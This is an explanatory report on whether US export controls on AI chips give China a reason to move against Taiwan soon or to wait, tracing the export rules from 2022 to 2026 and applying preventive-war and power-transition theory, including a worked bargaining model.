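# Whether denying China AI chips gives Beijing a reason to act on Taiwan soon or to wait

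## The chips, the island and the export rules

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the best of these chips, most of them in Taiwan, which the Chinese government claims as its own and has not ruled out taking by force. People disagree about how the restrictions affect the risk of war. Some argue that they give China's leaders a reason to act on Taiwan soon, because China falls further behind every year in a technology that may come to decide military strength. Others argue that China still needs foreign chips while it builds its own industry, so its leaders have a reason to wait until they can make what they need at home.

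Both views depend on who makes what, what Washington has forbidden, and what kind of force Beijing might use. The export rules have changed almost every year and have not always become stricter.

### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run AI models. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does thousands of these multiplications at once, while a laptop's main processor does a few. Nvidia, an American company, sells the most widely used AI chips. They are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip first used to draw video game images. Nvidia's generations include, in order, Hopper (which includes the H100, the H200 and the weaker H20), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The leading Chinese line is Huawei's Ascend. Compute is the total calculating capacity of a country's or company's AI chips. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents,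 where one unit is the on-paper performance of a single H100.

Nvidia owns no chip factories (fabs). It sends its designs to TSMC, whose fabs print them in layers onto silicon discs. For the finest layers, TSMC uses EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines for this, and China is not allowed to buy them. Ordinary memory supplies data much more slowly than the processor can use it, so the processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit right beside it. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does most of the packaging, the last step, which joins the processor and memory on a shared base with wiring too fine for an ordinary circuit board.

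Most other leading designers, including AMD, Google and Amazon, also have TSMC make their AI chips. Samsung and Intel run advanced fabs but have won little of this business. One reason is that a fab's yield, the share of chips on each disc that work, improves with practice, and TSMC gets most of the practice. TSMC has built fabs abroad, and its Arizona plant began producing Blackwell chips in 2025, but those chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

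China also has its own chip designers and fabs. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) describes Chinese firms making serviceable AI chips with older tools, but very inefficiently and in far smaller numbers than the country wants.

### The export rules, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. The rule covered advanced AI chips, computers containing them, chipmaking equipment, and supplies for Chinese supercomputers and chip plants, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters needed a license, which BIS would normally refuse. The rule also bound TSMC, a foreign company, because Washington claims authority over many goods that foreign companies make with American software or equipment, and every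 leading fab uses both.

That rule covered only chips that both calculated fast and exchanged data fast with other chips. Nvidia kept the calculating speed, slowed the links, and legally sold the resulting chips to China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and judged chips by calculating power alone, either in total or relative to the chip's size. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, notes that the tightened controls also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, anywhere in the world. BIS also blacklisted 13 Chinese entities that develop advanced chips. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, any foundry (a fab that makes chips to other companies' designs) would now need a license to supply them. Without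 that requirement, a Chinese designer could have had TSMC make the kind of chips that Nvidia could no longer sell to the designer's customers.

China could still try to make its own chips, and the next rules restricted the means of doing so. The Dutch government had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added controls on other chipmaking equipment and, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains, on HBM. These measures bear most directly on Chinese self-sufficiency because they delay the day when China stops needing foreign chips, whereas a ban on finished chips reduces the compute it has now.

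The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last days, in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out how foundries and packaging firms had to check their customers. In effect, they had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer was a restricted AI chip until someone showed otherwise. The other, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licenses. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

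Policy then loosened, though not smoothly. The administration halted sales of the H20, a Hopper chip that Nvidia had weakened to fit under the American limits, in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips, including the much stronger H200. The conditions in the Federal Register were strict on paper. For example, shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American users, and the seller could not divert foundry capacity from American orders. The chips also had to pass through the United States, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis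 News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

Nvidia needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's to sell the H200 in China. Bresnick wrote in June 2026 that Beijing had not yet approved imports of the chip and had told Chinese data center operators to get more than half of their chips from domestic producers. In mid-July a Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August Beijing was granting import licenses case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia went on to sell $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter,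 according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

Technopolis News reports that China was refusing most deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chip. It cites the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who says Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. A government that saw its chip shortage as an emergency would be unlikely to turn good chips away. But the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, and Washington could have cut off the supply at any time, so the refusals may show only that Beijing did not want its companies to depend on it.

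American policy shifted back in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to a Chinese businesswoman who had led Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia has since reinstated him. On November 17 Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China.

A new BIS rule, in force since November 19, covers a different channel, the renting of chips in third countries. Exporters now need a license for AI chips they know will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. One H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a small facility by current standards.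 The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and makes it harder for Chinese designers to get AI chips from foreign foundries through shell companies. The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, forecast that the new rules could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data center revenue the following year, which suggests that the rental trade had grown large.

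The timing had a lot to do with diplomacy and scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. In ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), President Trump suggests that the commerce secretary may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing.

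In early December 2026, a Chinese company could not legally buy Blackwell chips, could not get the H200 from Nvidia although the rules still allowed it, and could not rent much compute abroad unless the chips' supplier had a license. How much it could get illegally is unclear. Huang conceded to senators that smuggling happens, but McGuire complains that the testimony did not establish how many chips were diverted.

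Congress may soon write some of this into law. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that lawmakers were pressing in November for at least four bills on chip exports. McGuire expects three measures to pass by the end of the year, though none of them was law on December 5. The AI Overwatch Act would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would bar exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the best chip-printing tools that China can still buy. The Chip Security Act would make companies track advanced chips after export. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach all three to the annual defense bill. A Brookings scholar in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in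 chip sales* (2026) thinks Trump would have to sign that bill.

In June 2026, exporting AI chips to China without authorization was not a crime in Taiwan. The government was planning curbs on AI chip sales to China to match the American ones, as The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026) reported, but leaders in Taipei had voiced discomfort about restricting such a valuable industry.

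### The dispute over Taiwan and the forms of force

Beijing's claim to Taiwan predates TSMC by almost four decades, so chip denial could at most change when or how China acts on it. In 1949 the Nationalists, the losing side in the Chinese Civil War, moved their government to Taiwan. The People's Republic of China has claimed the island ever since but has never governed it. Beijing prefers to unify the two peacefully but reserves the right to use force, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over Taiwan*, and President Xi Jinping has said unification should happen by 2049. Taiwan is now a democracy of about 23 million people, and its two main parties disagree over how close its ties to the mainland should be. When the Democratic Progressive Party took office in 2016 and declined to endorse the formula that there is only one China, Beijing cut off official contact. The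 United States sells Taiwan weapons but has traditionally avoided saying exactly how it would respond to an invasion.

China could act against Taiwan in three main ways. In a quarantine, its coast guard would take control of shipping to the island, for instance by ordering vessels to submit to inspection and turning some of them back. Beijing would call this law enforcement. It could limit the measure to a few goods or ports and drop it without having fought, and it would leave Taiwan and the United States to decide whether to shoot first. A blockade is a military operation in which the navy and air force close the island's ports and airspace and threaten to attack whatever tries to get through, to force Taiwan to give in. International law treats it as an act of war. An invasion means landing an army and holding the island, probably after heavy missile and air strikes. The strait is about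 70 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, and Taiwan's mountains and crowded western coast make large landings difficult.

A quarantine needs far less preparation than an invasion, and Beijing could attempt one at fairly short notice. Evidence that China is not ready to invade therefore does not rule out its using other kinds of force.

### What the year 2027 means

Much of the public discussion of timing focuses on 2027. Xi has instructed the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, to be ready by then to seize Taiwan if ordered, and the year is also the army's hundredth anniversary. The date became well known in Washington in March 2021, when Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of American forces in the Indo-Pacific, warned Congress of a threat to Taiwan within six years, a period since called the "Davidson window". The US Army in the Pacific still plans around it, but its commander,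 General Ronald Clark, said in October 2026 that the year is a deadline for preparedness and not a forecast of war, according to the news report *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026).

American intelligence agencies distinguish an order to be able to invade from a decision to invade. Their annual assessment of March 2026 found that Chinese leaders were not planning to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for taking control of the island. It also said that Chinese officials recognize the high risk that a landing would fail, especially if the United States intervened. By October, according to a Reuters report summarized by the Council on Foreign Relations, American officials increasingly thought an invasion before 2028 unlikely. They cited purges that had set back the army's readiness and Beijing's interest in the outcome of Taiwan's 2028 election. These are judgments about intentions,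 which outsiders can easily get wrong. The order of events is more certain. Davidson's warning came 19 months before the first chip rule, so the worry about 2027 predates chip denial.

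## Preventive war and what makes a window close

If Beijing attacked Taiwan because of chip denial, it would be fighting a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be in a weaker position if it fights or bargains later. Political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when falling behind gives a state a reason to fight, and the conditions are narrower than talk of a "closing window" suggests.

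### Prevention, preemption and opportunism

Levy, in *Preventive War*, defines the term narrowly as a strategy of using military force to prevent an unfavorable shift in power between two states. The reasoning is "better now than later". Leaders who reason this way need not expect an attack. They may fear that a stronger rival will drive harder bargains and keep raising its demands, or that war will come anyway when they are less able to win it.

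A closing window is a period in which force offers a state better prospects than it will later. It can be a window of opportunity, when a chance to gain something is fading, or a window of vulnerability, when the state is becoming easier to hurt. Chinese leaders could see both at once if they expected American AI to make an invasion of Taiwan harder every year and to leave China itself more exposed.

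Preemption means striking first because the other side seems about to attack. Van Evera's MIT lecture notes, *Military Power and the Causes of War*, give Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as an example. Preemption depends on an advantage in moving first, which tempts both sides. If Israel gains by striking first, so does Egypt. A closing window, by contrast, makes the weakening state want any war to come early, while its rival would rather put it off. Levy adds that leaders who preempt do not want war but think they have no choice, whereas leaders with a preventive motive want a war soon. They may still prefer to provoke the rival into starting it. By Levy's account, German leaders in 1914 wanted a war to stop Russia's rise but insisted on letting Russia mobilize first.

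An opportunistic state attacks because it expects to win and wants the gains, even if it has no fear of the future. Beijing would be acting opportunistically if it invaded Taiwan because American carriers were busy in another ocean and it expected little resistance. In real cases, opportunism can be hard to tell from prevention, because a good chance to attack often won't last. One way to separate the motives is to imagine that the balance of power would stay the same for decades, in which case only a state with an opportunistic motive would still attack.

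Better surveillance and well-protected forces make preemption less tempting because they reduce the gain from a surprise attack. They do much less to reduce a preventive motive, which comes from the trend in the balance of power. Chip denial affects that trend, but it gives Chinese leaders no reason to think that Taiwan or the United States is about to attack them.

Levy prefers the term "preventive motive" to "preventive war" because most wars have several causes, and he can think of none for which the preventive motive alone was enough. The same caution applies to Taiwan, because Beijing had a motive for war long before it had a chip shortage. Chip denial could add to the pressure to act without being the main reason for a war, and most of the serious disagreement is about how much it adds.

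Some scholars use the term "preventive war" more loosely and include wars that states fight to avoid a loss of prestige or a breakdown of international order. Levy thinks this groups too many different things under one term. If Beijing attacked Taiwan because the island's politics seemed to be drifting toward formal independence, many people would call the war preventive, but under Levy's definition it would count only if Beijing also expected to lose military power relative to its rivals. A fear of falling behind in AI fits Levy's definition better, provided that Chinese leaders expect AI to affect military power.

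### Why a weakening state cannot simply make a deal

Losing ground does not by itself explain a war. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because both sides lose something by fighting, there should normally be a settlement they both prefer. Suppose two parties are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth an average of $30 to each, or $50 minus the $20, so any peaceful split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than war. If rational leaders fight anyway, something must have kept them from finding such a split or from trusting each other to stick to it.

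One obstacle is secrecy. Leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals do not, and they have reasons to bluff, so they can misjudge how much the other side will concede. The other obstacle is a commitment problem, which can arise even when nobody is hiding anything. A state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to exploit it later. While it is still weak, it would gladly make concessions and promise future restraint to avoid being attacked. But its rival knows from the start that once the state is strong it can demand more, and that no court or police force can hold it to its word.

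In this account, the weakening state fights because it expects a worse peace later, even if it does not fear invasion. Fearon's example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. If Iraq had then conquered Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have had a great deal of leverage over a country that relied on imported oil. Germany had a similar fear of Russia before the First World War. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but the promise was hardly worth making because it was plainly unenforceable. Fearon does not think the preventive motive caused that war on its own, but it made leaders in Berlin much more willing to risk war.

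American leaders would have the same difficulty with AI. They could promise never to use a lead in AI to pressure China, but Beijing would have to trust the current president and every later one. Washington has not kept a steady policy even on chip sales, and reversed its position on the H20 in 2025. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. It calls the danger "pre-emptive" war, though in Levy's terms a state that attacked mainly to avoid being weaker later would be acting preventively.

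### When decline makes war pay

A simple version of Fearon's model of the commitment problem shows how much decline is enough to cause war. Two states divide something worth 1 in each period to whoever controls all of it. In every period the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war controls everything from then on. The declining state's chance of winning is p₁ if it fights now and falls to p₂ from the next period onward. Fighting imposes a one-time loss of c on it.

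Both states value the future less than the present. A benefit one period away is worth a fraction δ of the same benefit today, a benefit two periods away is worth a fraction δ², and so on. If full control is worth 1 per period, full control forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + ... = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9.

For the declining state, war now is worth its chance of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost:

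p₁/(1 − δ) − c

If it waits, it will face a stronger rival. The rival will then leave it just enough to make fighting not worthwhile, which is as much as it could expect from a war at the new odds, p₂/(1 − δ) − c. Seen from today, that amount counts only δ times as much. The most that the rival can offer in the meantime is everything for the current period, which is worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most:

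1 + δ[p₂/(1 − δ) − c]

The declining state attacks even if it is offered everything today when war now is worth more than this. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives the condition:

p₁ − δp₂ > (1 − δ) + c(1 − δ)²

This is the same as Fearon's condition, except that p₁ and p₂ here are the declining state's chances of winning, whereas Fearon uses the rising state's.

If δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.6 and c = 4, war now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2 to the declining state. The right-hand side of the condition is 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.14, so the state attacks if 0.6 − 0.9p₂ is more than 0.14, or p₂ is below about 0.51. A fall of about nine percentage points in its chance of winning is enough to make it attack, even though its rival would give it everything for one period.

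The table shows what the declining state would need today, in each case, to be as well off at peace as at war.

| Odds of winning later (p₂) | Value today of what it gets from the next period on | What it needs today to match war now (worth 2) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.55 | War, because it needs more than everything |
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.01 | War, by a hair |
| 0.55 | 1.35 | 0.65 | A deal is possible |
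| 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.20 | A deal is possible |
| 0.65 | 2.25 | Nothing | Waiting is better even with no deal |

The last row shows the case for waiting. If Chinese leaders expect their odds to improve, even from 0.60 to a little over 0.62, they do better by waiting than by fighting now, though they get nothing in the meantime. Small changes in their expectations can therefore give them a reason to wait rather than act soon.

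The formula applies only if a later war would still be worth fighting. If p₂ falls below c(1 − δ), which is 0.4 with these numbers, the declining state would lose more from a later war than it could expect to win. Its threat to fight would then not be credible, and its rival could take everything from the next period on. Waiting would be worth only the 1 that the declining state gets today. War now is worth 2, so in this example the declining state still attacks, even though the formula no longer applies.

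Assuming an offer of "everything today" is also generous, because Washington cannot hand over Taiwan for a year. The things it could offer, such as chips, trade or fewer arms sales, might be worth much less to Beijing. If the best available offer were worth 0.5, the threshold for p₂ would rise to about 0.57, and a fall of little more than three points would lead to war.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the declining state's odds of winning fell by one point per period, starting from 0.60, the rising state could keep the peace by giving up about 0.29 in the first period and slightly less in each later one. After nine periods the odds would have fallen by nine points, a drop that would cause war if it happened all at once. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds that in several kinds of conflict, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one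 period is larger than the surplus from peace, which is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting.

People who expect AI to give one country a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate its rivals, are predicting a large and sudden shift in power, while those who expect armies to absorb AI gradually, as they did computers, are predicting a slow one. The same chip shortage could produce either shift, but only the sudden one fits the model's path to war well.

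The cost of war hardly matters in the formula, since c is multiplied by only 0.01, partly because of how Fearon set up the bargaining. A high cost makes war now less attractive, but it also weakens the declining state's threat to fight later, so its rival can leave it with less. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers, and so keeps whatever peace saves, and war permanently destroys a fraction of the prize. If both sides care a lot about the future and war destroys a fifth of the prize, the declining state's chance of winning must fall by more than 25 percentage points before it prefers to fight. The decline needed to make war preferable thus depends heavily on how destructive the war would be and which side has more bargaining power.

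### Why a closing window is not enough

Fearon's condition can hold only if war now is worth something to the declining state. In the example, war cost 4 and was worth 2. If the cost rises to 5, war is worth 1, the same as an offer of everything for one period, so the state gains nothing by fighting instead of taking that offer, however far its odds of winning fall afterward. If the cost rises above 6, war is worth less than nothing, and the state would rather lose the whole prize than fight. Beijing has gone without Taiwan since 1949. One plausible reason is that its leaders have usually thought a war would leave them worse off than the peace they had.

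A second example, also with invented numbers, fits that situation better. Suppose that Chinese leaders rate continued peace at 0, war now at −10 and war later at −30. The window is closing quickly, since a later war would be three times as bad for them as an early one. But they can also choose peace, which is still their best option. As long as they can count on peace lasting, they would prefer war now only if they rated peace below −10.

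They may not be able to count on it. If waiting brings war later with probability q and peace otherwise, waiting is worth −30q on average, which is worse than the −10 from war now when q is more than one third. Someone who thinks war with the United States is inevitable should want it now, and someone who thinks it is unlikely should wait, even if they agree about the military trend. If the AI gap lowers the value of a later war to, say, −60, the threshold falls to one sixth. A growing gap thus strengthens the case for an early war, but only if leaders already see a fair chance of war later or if the gap also makes peace worse for them.

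Peace could become that bad if a stronger rival demanded more and more, as in Fearon's account, or if arming became too expensive. Powell describes a separate path to war, in which a state fights because it expects one attempt to remove a threat to cost less than deterring it year after year. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, also lists the costs of peace as a separate cause. China would bear such costs if it had to make up for poor AI with many more ships and missiles, but it is a much stronger claim that they would exceed the cost of a war with the United States.

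War may also fail to remove the danger. In Fearon's model, the winner keeps the prize forever and the rivalry ends. After a war over Taiwan, the United States would still be a rival, probably with most of its AI industry intact and certainly resentful. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, in Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), argues that in the vast majority of past cases, countries that attacked to prevent a future danger helped create it, because the attack left hostility and a desire for revenge. If Chinese leaders expect this, they should see war now as much less attractive than the losses from the fighting alone would suggest.

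Levy quotes the nineteenth-century German statesman Otto von Bismarck, who compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death", and notes that states in decline often have less drastic remedies, such as looking for allies, building up their weapons or repairing their economies. China's obvious remedies are to build its own chip industry, rent or smuggle foreign chips, and bargain with Washington over the rules. These remedies only have to make waiting better than war, even if they don't close the gap completely.

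*War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that chance partly determines whether a particular dispute ends in war. The models are therefore better at showing whether a policy makes an attack more or less likely than at predicting one. Most of the disagreement over export rules is about which of these effects they have.

### What chip denial can change

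The two examples leave three factors that chip denial can affect: the odds of success, the losses from war and the value of continued peace.

Chip denial makes early action more attractive if it lowers China's later odds of success more than its present ones, as in the usual closing-window argument. But if a shortage of compute already hampers Chinese planners and weapons designers, chip denial lowers the present odds too. In the first worked example, cutting both p₁ and p₂ by 0.1 would reduce the value of war now from 2 to 1, and the declining state would no longer gain by rejecting an offer of everything today. If Chinese leaders expect to catch up once they can make good chips at home, their later odds may be better than their present ones, which would give them a reason to wait.

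The cost of war depends partly on what China would lose by it. A war could stop the flow of chips from Taiwan and from foreign companies that rely on Taiwan. The "silicon shield" is the idea that this prospect protects Taiwan, because China and others would lose access to chips. Restricting China's chip purchases reduces what it would lose in a war. In the example, this reduction matters most when the cost is already near the point at which war stops being worthwhile. Lowering c from 5.5 to 4 makes it possible for war to beat a full offer, whereas lowering it from 4 to 3 only moves the threshold for p₂ from 0.51 to 0.52.

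Denying China chips makes continued peace less valuable to Beijing if it takes away foreign technology that China would otherwise have, or if Chinese leaders see it as the start of a campaign to hold their country down. Loosening the rules could have the opposite effect. Fearon points out that a rising state sometimes has a reason to give away part of its new strength so that its rival will not attack. European powers once followed a similar practice called compensation, in which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains. Selling China some good chips would be a modern equivalent. It would make peace more valuable to Beijing and slow the shift in power, but it would also strengthen a possible attacker.

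A single export rule can increase the incentive for war through one of the three terms and reduce it through another. A rule that left China militarily weaker for decades might also leave it with less to lose.

### The closing-window argument, premise by premise

In full, the argument that chip denial gives Beijing a reason to act on Taiwan soon has five premises:

1. The AI gap, measured in compute, will grow while chip denial lasts.
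2. The gap will weaken China lastingly, either in war or in bargaining.
3. Force against Taiwan would help, by reducing that weakness or by winning something that China could not win later.
4. Using force soon would be better for China than waiting and better than every cheaper remedy.
5. China's leaders believe all of this.

Most public versions of the argument describe the growing gap in compute but leave the later steps unstated. A gap in compute does not necessarily create a gap in military power. Chinese companies could have far fewer chips than American ones and still make models good enough for the Chinese military, or American forces could be slow to adopt their country's better models.

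A state that expects its weakness to be temporary has a reason to wait. Levy's example is Britain in the mid-1930s, where leaders' expectation that Germany's military advantage would be temporary was critical to their choosing appeasement over war. People who think chip denial gives Beijing a reason to wait can agree that the gap is growing now, because they expect China's own chip industry to shrink it later. A government that expects this has little reason to risk war while it is weakest.

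An attack on Taiwan would differ from a standard preventive war, in which a state attacks a rising rival to weaken it, because the rising power in AI is the United States. Force could still make sense in two ways. Beijing might hope to narrow the gap by seizing or destroying the fabs on which the American lead depends. Or it might want Taiwan for long-standing reasons and fear that American AI will soon make the island too hard to take, a motive that doesn't depend on the fabs. Evidence against one explanation does not count against the other. For example, showing that China could not run captured fabs would not rebut the claim that Beijing is worried about American drones.

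The kind of force also matters. Only a successful invasion, or a blockade that made Taiwan surrender, would settle control of the island for good, as war does in Fearon's model. A quarantine would involve much smaller losses but might settle nothing, and it could speed up the American and Taiwanese military preparations that Beijing was trying to get ahead of.

How war compares with waiting and with less drastic remedies matters most. Levy's survey of the subject suggests that force would be the better choice only if the loss of power were large and permanent, the rival seemed likely to exploit it, the odds of winning now were good and the likely losses tolerable, and there were no other way to make up for the lost power. Each of these conditions is a matter of degree, and Chinese leaders could believe that most of them hold and still choose to build a chip factory instead of going to war.

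Levy's *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) traces the preventive motive to leaders' perceptions that their country is losing power, and those perceptions can be wrong. Van Evera's notes describe windows as often perceived but rarely real. If that is right, showing that China's window is not really closing does not remove the danger. A Chinese leader who wrongly concluded that American AI would make Taiwan unreachable by 2030 would have the same motive for war as one who concluded this correctly. Conversely, leaders who were too confident in Huawei's plans, or who never connected chips with the military balance, would feel no pressure to act early even if China's position were getting worse.

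## Whether states that fear decline attack: theories and the case of Japan in 1941

Fearon's model shows when a declining state would gain by attacking, but real governments may not behave that way. Political scientists have three main theories about which states start great wars. The first implies that chip denial should lower the risk of a Chinese attack, the second that it should raise that risk, and the third that the effect depends on what Chinese leaders expect to be able to buy in future. People arguing about chips most often cite Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, four months after Washington cut off its oil.

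### Power transition theory

The American political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out power transition theory in a 1958 textbook, *World Politics*. He pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top that shapes the rules of trade and diplomacy to suit itself and its friends. Below it are other great powers, some content with those rules and some not. A power transition occurs when a rising state approaches and then overtakes the dominant one. Organski thought that this was the dangerous time, because a dissatisfied challenger then has a fair chance of winning a war, and that peace was safest when the dominant state was far ahead. His followers define parity as the point where the challenger has 80 percent of the dominant state's power, according to Levy in DiCicco, Chong and colleagues' *Roundtable XII-2* (2020), a set of reviews of a book by the political scientist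 Steve Chan.

If AI makes up a good part of national power, denying China chips keeps it below parity with the United States for longer. The wider gap should make war less likely, because a challenger that is far behind has little hope of winning, however much it dislikes its position. This is nearly the opposite of the closing-window argument.

But the theory's second condition is dissatisfaction, which chip denial probably increases. The theory provides no way to weigh China's loss of power against its greater dissatisfaction, so a weaker but angrier China could be more dangerous or less. Even a defender of the theory concedes in the roundtable that researchers have not fully worked out how to measure dissatisfaction.

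These studies also have trouble measuring power. Most use gross domestic product (GDP) or an index of broad national totals. *Deficiency of Disparity* points out that this assumes a country can turn its whole economy to war, and leaves out its readiness and its ability to send forces abroad. At market exchange rates, China's economy is about two thirds the size of the American one. Adjusted for China's lower prices, it had overtaken that of the United States by 2014 (Trigkas 2023, *The Danger of Treating China as a "Peaking Power"*). Chip denial would change either figure noticeably only if AI came to drive economic growth.

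The theory's supporters also disagree about when the challenger attacks. Organski first said it would attack before overtaking the leader. In 1980 he and Jacek Kugler looked at more cases and concluded that it attacked afterward. In a 2000 book, Ronald Tammen and others argued that the probability of war rises before the overtaking and falls after it. Levy regards the question as unresolved and thinks it exposes a gap in the reasoning. A rising state that attacks while it is still weaker gives up the advantage of waiting, which Organski himself called "foolish". The leading state is the one with a reason to hurry, because it is losing ground. By this logic, if China is the challenger, it should be patient and Washington should be tempted to fight early.

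### How often shifts in power lead to war

The best-known count comes from Graham Allison of Harvard, who popularized a version of Organski's idea as the "Thucydides Trap". He found 16 cases since 1500 in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 ended in war. Lynch and Hoffman (2020) reviewed several recent studies and also found that the vast majority of great-power transitions since 1500 involved war.

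Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, concluded almost the opposite. They found that power transitions are very rare, have mostly been peaceful, and more often result from wars than cause them. A Washington Monthly article (2016) makes the same argument using Lebow's data on 94 wars since 1648 that involved great or rising powers.

The two sides are partly counting different things. If a country becomes dominant by winning a major war, a list of power transitions will include that war even if the shift in power did not cause it. The samples are also small. If historians reclassified three of Allison's wars, the rate would drop from 75 percent to 56 percent. None of these counts can be used to estimate the probability of war over Taiwan.

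*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) tests the preventive motive more directly. It uses a statistical model of how strong each state could expect to become, and finds that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, another state becomes more likely to start a war against it. This supports Fearon's reasoning, and for China the state with improving odds would be the United States. But most pairs of states never come close to fighting, so the probability of war can be small even after a large proportional increase.

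### Peaking powers

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, two American scholars of foreign policy, think the dangerous moment comes when a rising country stops rising. Such a country, a "peaking power," has grown fast, acquired large ambitions and a strong military, and then sees its growth ending before it has got what it wanted. An early version of the idea appeared in *The American Interest* in 2018. They applied it to China in "China Is a Declining Power" (*Foreign Policy*, 2021) and in a 2022 book, *Danger Zone*. They argue that debt, an aging population and hostile neighbors have already halted China's rise, and that its leaders may gamble while they still can.

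In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Beckley identifies nearly a dozen great powers of the past 150 years that grew by at least 3.5 percent a year for a decade and then saw their average growth fall by half or more over the next. By his account, none of them quietly accepted slower growth, but their responses varied widely. Russia occupied parts of Korea and Manchuria with 170,000 troops around 1900. France sent 14,000 troops to its former colonies in Africa in the 1970s. Japan, in the same decade, mostly lent money to its companies and bought foreign mines, firms and real estate, though it also built up its navy and air force.

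Beckley attributes the difference to two conditions: whether foreign markets were closing and whether the state dominated the economy. Five countries met both (Imperial Russia, Imperial Japan, Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union and present-day Russia), and all five turned to military coercion or conquest. Japan is the most useful comparison because it appears twice. It went to war when it faced closing markets in the 1930s, but not when markets were open to it in the 1970s.

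Chip denial closes one more market to China. It makes the country's existing problems of debt and aging harder to outgrow, so on this theory it should raise the risk of war. Yet Beckley supports it. *Desperate Times* called for Washington to restrict AI chips but warned that a full technological embargo could goad China into war. *The Dangers of Peak China* (Beckley 2023), written a year after the first chip rule, approved of targeted controls on advanced semiconductors. He feared that the United States would choke China's economy and talk tough over Taiwan without putting enough missiles and drones nearby to deter an attack. Someone can therefore accept the theory and still favor chip denial, if the defenses arrive in time.

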